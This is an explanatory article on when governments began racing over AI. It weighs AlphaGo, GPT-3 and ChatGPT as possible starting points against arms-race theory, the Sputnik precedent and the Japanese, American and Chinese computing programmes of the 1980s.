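# When did governments start racing over AI? AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the dating of a military AI race

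## Which AI releases are said to have started a race between governments?

Since the mid-2010s, politicians, journalists and analysts have described the United States and China as racing each other over artificial intelligence (AI), with Russia and several smaller powers behind them. Governments have published national AI plans, paid for research and computing, and restricted the sale of advanced chips to rivals. Armed forces have begun to use AI to sort surveillance footage and steer drones. Many accounts of the race give it a starting point, often something a company did in public, such as a board-game match or the launch of a chatbot.

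The Pentagon is the headquarters of the United States Department of Defense and the usual shorthand for the department. The State Council is China's cabinet. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), take orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not the State Council, so a plan the cabinet publishes is not necessarily the military's plan.

### The releases

The earliest candidate is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go made by DeepMind, a British start-up that Google had bought in 2014. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat the South Korean Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board positions, too many for any computer to check. DeepMind therefore used machine learning, in which engineers let a system find its own rules from examples or from trial and error. DeepMind's co-founder,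 Demis Hassabis (2026), explains in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training made it favour the moves that had led to wins. In a match it searched only the small set of moves that its training had marked as promising.

Hassabis says AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible, and Google wrote after the match that the result had surprised everyone, including its own team. People had some warning, because AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind had made that public in January 2016. But Fan ranked far below Lee, who expected to win in a landslide.

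Writers use the size of the Chinese audience to argue that the match shook the country, but the reported figures do not fit together well. Google reported tens of millions of viewers for the live streams in China, plus 200 million page views for a hashtag on the Chinese network Sina Weibo. Hassabis gives over 200 million viewers, apparently for the whole world. Kai-Fu Lee, in an excerpt from *AI Superpowers* (2018), gives more than 280 million in China alone. The audience was certainly enormous, but the exact number is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

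AlphaGo's other famous match took place in May 2017 in Wuzhen, in eastern China, where it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. The result could hardly have surprised anyone who followed the game, because an upgraded AlphaGo had already beaten Ke online during a run of 60 straight wins around the New Year. The setting was new, though. Google staged the event with Chinese sports authorities, but China barred live streams of it.

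The next candidate is GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, presented in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Engineers train a large language model on vast amounts of text until it can produce text of its own. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Developers normally had to retrain a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3 they could type an instruction and a few examples, typically 10 to 100, and often get a usable answer without retraining. On a test of trivia questions, its score rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with some, which matched or beat the scores of systems that developers had tuned for the test. Human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from real ones.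 The paper also lists tests on which GPT-3 still did badly, including some of reading comprehension.

GPT-3 got far more press coverage than an advance in language processing normally does, as Dale (2020) noted in *GPT-3*, and much of the coverage was anxious. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* opens with an early user who felt that playing with the system was like seeing the future. Most people could only read about it, because OpenAI kept the model private and gave access only to selected users from a waiting list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the hype was "way too much".

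Several systems that turn a written description into a picture appeared in 2022. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April. Google announced two rivals, Imagen and Parti, in May but released neither. Midjourney followed, and in August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. More than 1.5 million people tried the test version of DALL-E 2, according to *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A Midjourney picture won an art competition in Colorado. Altman told MIT Technology Review (2022) that this was the first AI technology to have "caught fire with regular people". The Conversation pointed out that Stable Diffusion, unlike the others, had open code that anyone could use and alter. Foreign companies and governments could therefore use it too.

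On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. It could answer questions, draft text and hold a conversation. Much of this ability was already two years old, but the public could now use it for free. In a test that December, reviewers of scientific abstracts missed about a third of those ChatGPT had written and mistook 14% of the human-written ones for machine work. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, reported from Hong Kong that conference speakers there were all discussing ChatGPT, although OpenAI did not offer it in Hong Kong or mainland China. Chinese internet users had found ways around the restriction.

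Companies released all of these systems. University researchers helped develop Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI began as a non-profit, but by the time of GPT-3 it had investors and a billion-dollar commitment from Microsoft. No government or military chose the release dates, so they mark when the public saw an ability. Officials may have known of it earlier, or may have taken no interest for years.

### Three competitions under one word

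"Race" covers at least three different contests in this literature, and they need not have begun together.

In the summer of 2020 Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, called GPT-3 "the trigger for 100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like", and expected them within months. His argument was about corporate budgets. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so any of them could afford a project a hundred times bigger. He mentioned states only as a possibility for later, if private money ran out. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, observed at the time that GPT-3 was also cheap by the standards of military and government budgets, but this doesn't show that governments were buying such systems. Even the company projects did not arrive as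 soon as Jones had predicted. Nine months later he found his post rather shrill and admitted that events had fallen well short of his fears.

States compete over research, industry and skilled people even when no weapons are involved. The standard example is the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council issued on 20 July 2017. DigiChina published its English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The plan set goals up to 2030, including making China the world's centre of AI innovation by that year. Its topics range from voice recognition to deep-sea robots, as Quartz reported, with military security as one item among many.

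The third contest is between armed forces. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who founded it, was worried about what the Chinese military might do with AI. The project began a month before AlphaGo played Ke Jie and three months before the State Council's plan.

These contests are hard to keep apart because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, a 2017 guest post on the Council on Foreign Relations website, Gregory Allen gives the example of a Chinese test site shared by the army and industry, which might test a luxury self-driving car one week and a self-driving tank the next. Government spending on such a site counts towards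 both industrial and military competition, and no budget line will show how much belongs to each.

Loose use of the phrase "arms race" adds to the confusion. Gordon writes that the fight between Washington and Beijing is becoming an "A.I. arms race", a phrase he takes from Dan Ives, who follows technology shares as an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush. The headline of a related story listed under Gordon's article ties the same phrase, also from Ives, to Microsoft's bet on ChatGPT. A reader could easily mistake a stock-market remark about Microsoft and a judgement about two governments for a single claim.

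### Trigger, accelerant or justification

"Started" is as ambiguous as "race". An event said to have started something may have been a trigger, an accelerant or a justification after the fact. Suppose a family buys a new boiler the week after a hard frost. The frost was a trigger if it cracked the old boiler, which nobody had thought of replacing, because without it the family would have bought a new one much later or not at all. It was an accelerant if they were already collecting quotes for the spring and the frost made them hurry or choose a bigger model. It was a justification after the fact if they had signed the contract in September and only cited the frost when the neighbours asked about the expense.

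A neighbour who sees the delivery van arrive after the frost cannot tell these cases apart without seeing the quotes and the date on the contract.

Claims that an AI release started a race between governments often rest on timing alone. Kai-Fu Lee points out that China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat by AlphaGo. He is right about the interval (54 days), but it would be consistent both with the match having prompted the plan and with officials having drafted it for a year and found the match a convenient occasion to publish. We could tell which happened only from a record of who was drafting what, and since when.

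### The published dates

Writers who name a starting point disagree about it. Allen picks AlphaGo's match in Seoul in March 2016. He argues that it was a Sputnik moment for China, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a national effort in 1957. In his account, the Chinese learned from the match that AI would decide future economic and military power and that they were behind. An August 2017 article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), a Washington think tank, treats the Seoul match and AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie together as a second Sputnik.

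Kai-Fu Lee uses the same comparison and also applies it to both matches. He opens his scene in Wuzhen in May 2017 and counts the weeks from then to the state plan, but he dates the "fever" among Chinese investors and engineers to the Seoul games a year earlier. He may be dating two of the competitions separately without saying so, since the fever is mainly about start-ups and venture capital and the plan is about the state.

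Two of these accounts, from CNAS and Quartz, also rely on a single *New York Times* report, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government said that the Go defeats had influenced its plans. The Sputnik comparison was also useful to the people who made it. Allen wanted Washington to spend more on AI research, and Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing's technology district. These interests don't make the comparison false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from the officials who wrote the plan.

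The headline of Gordon's January 2023 article implies that the race had begun before ChatGPT, though the article is sometimes read as dating the race to that release. The headline uses the word "salvo", a burst of fire in a fight already under way, and calls the race "growing". Much of his evidence also predates ChatGPT. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT appeared, partly because of China's focus on AI.

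Other summaries name no release. They date the start of a military AI race to the mid-2010s, with an escalation since 2023. That period includes both AlphaGo and ChatGPT, but the summaries don't identify either as the cause. Some contemporaries dated the race earlier. In 2014, two years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that an arms race was already in progress in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator.

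Allen wrote in 2017 that China had had its Sputnik moment but the United States had not, and he feared that Americans would wait for one until it was too late. If he was right about both countries, the Seoul match prompted only China's government to take AI seriously, and it is not obvious that a race can start with one government. If he was wrong about the United States, and the Pentagon was already taking AI seriously, then the American side of the race needs a starting date unrelated to Go.

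## How do you date the start of an arms race?

In *Arms Races*, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states", or by two coalitions, that results from conflicting aims or mutual fear. But he dated the start by the actions of only one side, which he called the challenger. The race formally begins when the challenger first increases its arms to change the balance of power with a particular rival.

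### What counts as the first move

The challenger is usually the weaker state and usually wants parity or superiority. Huntington thought the challenger's first arms increase was usually easy to find, because it comes with a major change of policy that the government tends to announce. He listed 13 races since 1840 and gave each a starting year. He dated the naval race between Britain and Germany from 1898, when Germany, until then a very minor naval power, began to build a serious fleet. That date does not depend on when Britain responded. But if Britain had never responded, there would have been only a German build-up, so Huntington's rule can date a race only after the other side has responded.

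Huntington did not count a build-up as an arms race if it had nothing to do with a rival. A government may order ships to help its shipyards or reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain number whatever other countries do. He saw no connection between the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s and the actions of any other power. He also rejected the idea of a general arms race among many countries, which he thought was either a coincidence or several two-sided rivalries added together. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask when the world began racing over military AI, because a race between the United States and China may have started at a different time from one between the United States and Russia.

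Colin Gray's definition in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971) requires more than a first move. The parties must see each other as adversaries, must be increasing or improving their arms quickly, and must be shaping their forces in light of the others' past, current and expected actions. By this standard, the Anglo-German race began sometime after 1898, once Britain was also building quickly with Germany in mind. It had certainly begun by 1909, when the British government, wrongly suspecting Germany of exceeding its announced programme, built four extra battleships. Two respectable definitions can therefore date the start of this very well-documented race up to eleven years apart.

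Gray also mentions likely future behaviour, which makes the start of a race harder to date. If each side is arming against what it expects the other to do, there may be no first move to find.

Neither definition addresses whether arming was wise. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. Sometimes it is, because the dangers around the state have grown. At other times, domestic interests have pushed the government into arming more than it should. The question is about causes and risks, but the answer affects where one would look for the start of a race. The start would be either the change abroad that made arming sensible, perhaps years before any money was spent, or the campaign by shipbuilders or generals that persuaded the government to arm.

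### Looking for the start in the numbers

One way to avoid arguing about motives is to look for a jump in military budgets, but researchers' findings have depended largely on the measure they chose. Miller (2025) recounts a long dispute over whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace identified a race in 28 of 99 cases of conflict between states, and 23 of those 28 ended in war. Paul Diehl could not reproduce the result. One problem was that Wallace's formula would probably also count cases in which only one side was arming. In a 1983 reanalysis, Diehl found 13 races in 86 cases, and three of the 13 ended in war. Susan Sample later tried many combinations of the competing measures and data sets and concluded that races are associated with war, though much less strongly than Wallace had thought.

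None of these researchers was mainly trying to date an arms race. But if they could not agree on whether one had taken place, they were unlikely to agree on the year it began.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) improved on this work by identifying arms races independently of disputes. Earlier researchers had started from disputes that had already broken out, so they could not have found a race that prevented one. Gibler and his colleagues looked for races between pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not the rivals were in a dispute, and found that races made both disputes and war more likely.

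Miller has rebuilt their list with newer data, and he summarises their rule in the notes to his data set, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*. Two rivals are in a race if each raises its military spending or personnel by at least 8% every year for at least three years. Three years of 8% growth add up to a rise of about 26%. Historical evidence must also show that the two were arming with each other in mind and that the timing was not a coincidence.

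That last condition raises the question of motives again, and Miller's notes show that he often had to use his judgement. He dropped a race between Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s because he could find only one year of mobilisation on the Somali side. He dropped another between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 because the two were already at war and their armies were growing to fight it. Where one side started a year before the other, he often extended the race by a year. Races are also rare under this rule. Only 95 of the 2,324 confrontations between rivals in his data came after the start of a mutual build-up.

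The 8% rule has a more basic weakness when applied to AI, because it is based on total military spending. If an army that spends 0.5% of its budget on AI quadruples that amount and keeps other spending the same, its total spending rises by 1.5%. That is far below the threshold, although the army's priorities may have changed completely. Miller himself doubts that anyone would recognise a modern race from simple spending, manpower or the number of boats.

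Even ship counts could mislead if they combined sail and steam. In the 1850s France concentrated on steam-powered battleships while Britain kept a large sailing fleet. By 1858, according to Huntington's figures, each navy had 29 steam battleships, and Britain had another 35 sailing ones to France's 10. Britain therefore led by 64 to 39 in total battleships but had no lead in steam battleships, the type that now decided battles.

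### Richardson's model

A different approach is to describe how two rivals affect each other and ask what has to change for a race to begin. In older theories, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes them, an arms race is a process of action and reaction. One state builds up its forces because it fears another, the other responds, and the response gives the first state a reason to build more. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, expressed this in two equations in the 1930s:

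dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is one country's yearly military spending and y is its rival's. The term dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, so it is positive when spending rises and negative when it falls. Three things determine that rate.

- ky is the reaction to the rival. The more the rival spends (y), the faster the first country raises its own spending, and k measures how strongly it reacts.
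- ax is the burden of what the country already spends. It has a minus sign because taxpayers resist further increases, and a measures how much they resist.
- g is everything that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons, such as an old grievance or an ambition to dominate the region.

The second equation describes the rival in the same way, where l is the strength of its reaction, b is its resistance to the expense, and h represents its grievances and ambitions.

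Suppose that a = b = 0.4, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1, and that both countries spend 10. The rival's spending raises each country's spending by 3 a year (0.3 × 10), the burden lowers it by 4 (0.4 × 10), and the grievance adds 1. These cancel out, so spending stays at 10. It also returns to 10 after a disturbance. If both countries spend 5, spending rises by 0.5 a year (1.5 − 2 + 1), and if both spend 15, it falls by 0.5 a year (4.5 − 6 + 1).

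If the grievances double, so that g and h are both 2, spending climbs more and more slowly and settles at 20, where 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. The countries are more heavily armed than before, but their spending is stable again.

Suppose g and h return to 1 but k and l rise to 0.5, so that each country reacts more strongly to the other. When both countries spend 10, each one's spending rises by 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 a year. At 20 the rise is 10 − 8 + 1 = 3, and at 100 it is 11. The more the two spend, the faster their spending grows, and it never settles. Spending settles only if a × b is greater than k × l, meaning that the two countries' resistance to the expense outweighs their reactions to each other. In both examples a × b is 0.16, while k × l is 0.09 in the original and 0.25 with the stronger reactions.

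A shock that increases g and h is therefore different from a change that increases k and l, even though both raise spending. Someone who sees only the first few budgets may not be able to tell which one happened. The table follows three versions of the example from the same starting level of 10, and adds a shock that multiplies g and h by five.

| Change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | In the long run |
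|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances doubled (g = h = 2) | 11.0 | 11.8 | 12.6 | Settles at 20 |
| Grievances raised fivefold (g = h = 5) | 13.8 | 17.3 | 20.4 | Settles at 50 |
| Reactions strengthened (k = l = 0.5) | 12.1 | 14.4 | 17.0 | Grows without limit |

The case with doubled grievances would fail the 8% rule because growth falls just below 8% in the second year. The other two cases would pass. The fivefold shock eventually levels off, but for the first three years it looks more alarming than the build-up that never stops.

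Two countries can also arm at the same time without reacting to each other. If k and l are zero, each country in the original example settles at 2.5 (g divided by a). If g and h then double, both rise to 5. On a graph, this would look just like a race. A new technology that both governments saw on the same day could have this effect, because each might want it for its own reasons.

The main weakness of Richardson's model is that its countries react by reflex. James Fearon has studied a model in which governments think ahead. Two evenly matched states may build up until neither could gain enough from a sudden surge in arms to make an attack worthwhile, and then stop. Or they may fight at the outset because they expect that reaching such a balance would cost too much. Spending that levels off could thus mean that the rivals have deterred each other, whereas Richardson would attribute it to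 taxpayers' fatigue. Downs, in *Arms Race*, adds that different races in history have followed different patterns of incentives. There is no good reason to expect one pair of equations to fit all of them. Richardson's equations are useful here mainly because they separate wanting more arms because a rival has them from wanting more arms for other reasons.

### The space race has at least four starting dates

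Whether Sputnik started the space race depends on what "start" means, but people who call an AI release a Sputnik moment usually assume that it did.

On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, an international research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Within days a Soviet scientist said his country intended to launch one too. The start of the space race can be dated to that summer, when the rivals declared the same goal, or to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union achieved it by putting Sputnik into orbit.

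Someone interested in institutions would choose 1958. In February the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), whose work included early space projects. In July President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency, which opened in October. Another possible start is 25 May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. After that speech, NASA's budget rose from just under $1 billion in fiscal year 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1965.

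These dates cover almost six years, for a race with two contestants and a huge public record.

Historians do think that Sputnik mattered. Walter McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), treats it as a break, after which the American government took charge of developing new technology on a scale it had avoided in peacetime. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), describes Eisenhower as confident in the country's defences and slow to understand how frightened the public was. Eisenhower still faced real pressure to do something visible.

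But much of what people credit to Sputnik was already under way. The American satellite project dated from 1955. That same year Eisenhower gave top priority to building missiles that could reach the Soviet Union, and by 1956 the Air Force was working on a spy satellite. NASA was new, but it took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915. Even the National Defense Education Act of September 1958, a standard example of Sputnik's influence because it paid for students of science and languages, grew out of work on federal student aid that members of Congress and officials had begun before the launch.

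Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing more than three and a half years after Sputnik. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had recently failed at the Bay of Pigs. Sputnik was part of the background to Kennedy's decision, but it is hard to call it the trigger.

### Four tests for a trigger

Political scientists would call Sputnik a focusing event. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), used the term for crises and disasters that draw officials' attention to a problem. He found that such events rarely change policy alone. They tend to change it when officials are already worried about the problem and somebody has a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed the definition to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or point to greater future harm,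 and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time.

Sputnik fits this definition only with some interpretation. The satellite itself was harmless, but it frightened people because a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city. Politicians and journalists had to make that connection for the public. A company's product launch needs even more interpretation before it looks like a threat to a country.

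The Sputnik case suggests four checks on any claimed trigger.

The order of events is the easiest to check. Sputnik cannot have caused the American satellite and missile programmes, because they were already running two years earlier. For a policy, the relevant date is when officials began drafting it or asked for the money, not when they published it.

The speed of a policy response can count against a supposed trigger in two ways. A large policy takes time to write, negotiate and fund, so one that appears within weeks was probably drafted before the event. One that appears after several years, as Kennedy's Moon goal did, has had time to acquire other causes. ARPA was created only four months after Sputnik, but it was a small office inside a department that already ran such research. The education act took eleven months, and its supporters had a head start.

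Another kind of evidence is attribution, the reasons policymakers gave for their policy. Public statements are weak evidence of this. After October 1957, supporters of schools, missiles and space research all stood to gain by citing Sputnik. Eisenhower had an interest in calming the public, and told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". Minutes, drafts and budget requests from the time are better evidence, especially if the writer had no reason to exaggerate or play down the event's importance.

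The remaining check is to compare other states that saw the same event. Britain and France also watched Sputnik pass overhead, and neither began a crash programme to put people in space, so the launch cannot have been enough by itself. The United States reacted so strongly because it was already a rival of the Soviet Union and could afford to. Comparison can also expose a false trigger. If countries that never noticed an event adopted the same policy in the same year, something else was probably driving them all.

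By these tests, Sputnik triggered the creation of ARPA, and probably of NASA in the form it took, but it accelerated missile programs and student aid. A single event can do both, so each policy has to be tested separately.

### Five markers of a military race

The trigger tests assess whether an event caused a policy, but not which policy marks the start of a military race. One might use five kinds of evidence to decide that.

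- Stated intent: a government announces a military goal, or says that it means to catch up with a rival. This tends to be the earliest sign and the cheapest, since a leader can announce a programme and never pay for it.
- Organisation: the armed forces create an office, a command or an agency for the new technology, as the Pentagon did with ARPA. Somebody now has a job and a reason to ask for a budget. But a new office can also be a substitute for doing anything.
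- Money: spending departs from its usual path. Between 1865 and 1884 British naval spending stayed between £9.5 million and £10.5 million in every year except two during a crisis, and French spending stayed between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. Huntington took this as a sign that the two navies were not racing. A clear break from such a pattern would be worth dating, though the budget alone would not explain it.
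- Fielded systems: soldiers or sailors have the new weapon and can use it. This is the hardest evidence to fake, but it comes late. Huntington dates the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946, three years before the first Soviet bomb test.
- Reaction to a rival: one side changes its plans because of what it has learned about the other. In February 1861 the British learned that France had begun a programme of ten more ironclads (warships with metal armour) on top of six already under way, and they responded by adding nine to their own fleet.

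Only evidence that at least one country is reacting to the other can distinguish a race from two countries arming at the same time for their own purposes. In Richardson's equations, this means evidence that k or l is above zero. A country can show all the other markers without having a rival in mind, as the United States did with its navy in the 1880s.

Governments sometimes say in writing that they are arming in response to other countries. The German army bill of 1880 added 25,000 men, and its preamble explained that military reforms outside Germany were bound to affect the strength of neighbouring countries. But Huntington noticed that states tend to describe their goals in absolute terms, as a force of a certain size that the country needs. In most such cases, he thought, the government wanted to hide how much superiority it was seeking, or did not want to admit to itself that it was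 competing. So a plan may be a reaction to a rival even if it doesn't name one.

### Why AI is hard to count

Most of the methods above come from studying things that observers can count. A battleship takes years to build, and foreign agents can watch it in the shipyard. It has almost no civilian use, and two battleships cost about twice as much as one.

An AI arms race is hard to date by counting weapons or watching for their launch, because an AI system is mostly software. Once engineers have trained a program to recognise vehicles in photographs, they can copy it onto a thousand machines at very little extra cost, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the effort behind them. The program may also have begun as a civilian product, since AI is dual-use. A drone can receive such software in an update, with no visible change and no launch ceremony to mark the date.

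Spending is an unreliable way to date the start of an arms race. An air force may buy AI as part of an aircraft contract, and its budget then lists only the aircraft. The computers that train and run military software may belong to a commercial company that also rents them to banks. Officials also have some freedom in what they call AI. An office can relabel an existing data-analysis project when the term is fashionable, which raises its AI budget without any new work. Real AI work may appear under another name if the term is out of fashion or the programme is secret.

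The comparison is harder still when rivals build what Huntington called complementary weapons rather than similar ones. If two navies both build battleships, counting them gives a fair idea of who is ahead. But if one side builds bombers and the other builds fighters to shoot them down, someone has to judge how well each would do against the other. Military AI is closer to the second case, because one country may use it to guide drones while its rival uses it to jam or detect them.

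The rivals themselves face the same difficulty. Huntington considered information about the other side's arms a precondition for a race, because a government cannot match forces it knows nothing about. The information did not have to be accurate, and governments have been wrong even about soldiers and aircraft, which spies could in principle count. In 1914 the German army believed that the French had 121,000 more men than it did, and the French believed that the Germans had 134,000 more. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force an extra $900 million after reports of Soviet aircraft production that later appeared to be considerably exaggerated.

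The room for error is much greater with software, and governments may react to a rival's press releases, published research or commercial products because they have no better evidence. A race could then begin with a false belief about a rival's military AI. A historian trying to date it would need to know what officials believed at the time as well as what the rival had built.

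## Did governments race over AI before AlphaGo?

In October 1981, more than 34 years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build computers capable of human intelligence. By the end of 1986, the United States, Britain, the European Community and China had started their own programmes that included work on AI. These programmes suggest that states were competing over AI well before the 2010s.

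### The Fifth Generation

MITI called its project the Fifth Generation Computer. Engineers counted four earlier generations, built with vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips that held a whole processor. Those machines were good at arithmetic, but the Japanese researchers wanted one that could reason. They started work in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi and chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given a list of parents and their children, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer could find all the grandparents without further instructions. Harder problems need a huge number of deductions, so Fuchi's team also planned to have many processors work on them at once.

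The planners had civilian uses in mind. They hoped the machines would raise productivity in small firms, save energy, support an ageing population and translate between languages. They also wanted to show that Japanese engineers could do more than improve on foreign inventions. Japan invited Britain to take part. The project cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate) over ten years.

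No fifth-generation computer existed, so foreigners were reacting to Japan's plan to build one and to its record in other industries. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002) judge in *Strategic Computing* that the United States was then ahead of Japan in virtually every important area of computing. But Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in memory chips and were challenging them in cars and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected the same to happen in computers.

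In 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made that case in a book called *The Fifth Generation*. Other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He had a stake in the matter, because the Pentagon's research agency had long funded his work and he recommended it to Congress as one of the bodies that could meet the Japanese challenge.

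### What other governments did

That agency was DARPA, known as ARPA until Congress added "Defense" to its name in 1972. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, on top of its existing computing budget. This was more than DARPA's computing office had spent in total during its first two decades.

DARPA planned three military demonstrations, one for each of the main services. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes them as systems meant to appeal to those services.

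- The Army was to get a driverless vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back.
- The Air Force was to get a "pilot's associate", software that would help a pilot with everything from navigation to battle tactics.
- The Navy was to get a battle management system that would estimate where enemy forces were, suggest strikes, simulate the results and draft a plan of operations.

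All three depended on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems of the time held about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's planners calculated that the land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, at least 70 times as fast as existing systems could. The Navy's system would need about 20,000 rules.

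The table sets DARPA's programme beside Japan's and the other large ones of the early 1980s.

| Programme | Who ran it | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade ministry | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) |
| Strategic Computing | The Pentagon | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| MCC | American companies | From 1983 | $300 million over eight years |
| Alvey | British government, with industry | 1984–1990 | £350 million, £200 million of it from the state |
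| ESPRIT | European Community, with industry | 1983–1998 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for 1984–1988, half of it from industry |

MCC, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, was a private consortium in which rival companies pooled their research. The American government's role was mainly to reduce the legal risk. Companies had worried that joint research would break antitrust laws, and in 1984 Congress reduced the damages they might have to pay. Alvey and ESPRIT covered information technology in general, so only some of their money went to AI.

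China's programme came last. Four senior scientists proposed it to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in March 1986, and it was named 863 after that date. NBR (2024), an American research institute, says the programme aimed to "leapfrog" in strategic technologies. It covered several fields besides computing, including space and biotechnology. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, describes its work on intelligent computing as a response to the American and Japanese programmes. If she is right, the Chinese state was reacting to foreign AI programmes 30 years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. But the four scientists were also reacting to President Reagan's much larger 1983 plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, popularly known as Star Wars.

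### Did Japan's announcement trigger the rest?

The four trigger tests (order, speed, attribution and comparison with other states) give the clearest result for DARPA because Roland and Shiman had access to many of its internal papers.

DARPA's managers wanted a bigger computing budget before they had heard of the Fifth Generation. Robert Kahn took over the agency's computing office in 1979, after several years of tight budgets, and made more funding a condition of accepting the job. By 1982 the office's budget had recovered to $82 million. Kahn wanted much more, because he thought that microchips, computer design and AI were all close to major advances. Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981 and asked his staff for ideas. Kahn's suggestion of a large computing programme reached him that autumn, just as MITI was unveiling the Fifth Generation. Roland and Shiman call the timing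 a coincidence.

Reagan signed the law that funded Strategic Computing on 8 December 1983, about 26 months after MITI's announcement. That was easily enough time for DARPA to plan such a programme from scratch, so the speed of the response doesn't count against Japan as a trigger.

In a draft from September 1982, Kahn asked for up to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and that AI was "the last bastion" of American leadership in computing. In the draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the foreign threat, although Kahn still called the programme "a fifth generation activity". The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "certain critical problems in defense" and the opportunity offered by recent advances in computing. The stated reason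 had changed twice in 13 months, but Kahn was still asking for money for the same three areas of research.

Cooper admitted as much to the historians. He and Kahn had visited Japan and come home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he recalled, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. He was speaking years later and may have exaggerated his own shrewdness, but the drafts support him. The way Roland and Shiman found their evidence also supports him, since many of their best documents came from former employees' attics and garages and not from DARPA, which never gave them complete access.

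Japan's announcement did help Strategic Computing win funding, because people in Congress really were alarmed. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Roland and Shiman think the Japanese threat did more than any other argument to sell the programme in Congress. Without it, Kahn would probably still have received some new money, because Reagan was already expanding the defence budget, but he would have been unlikely to get a billion dollars.

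The military demonstrations had a separate origin. Kahn's 1982 draft mostly left military uses for later, and he expected only one or two to get far within six years. Cooper made them central after members of Congress and their aides told him that a request of this size needed a clear result to show for it. Alarm about Japan helped DARPA get money for the robot vehicle, but nobody there proposed the vehicle to match a Japanese one.

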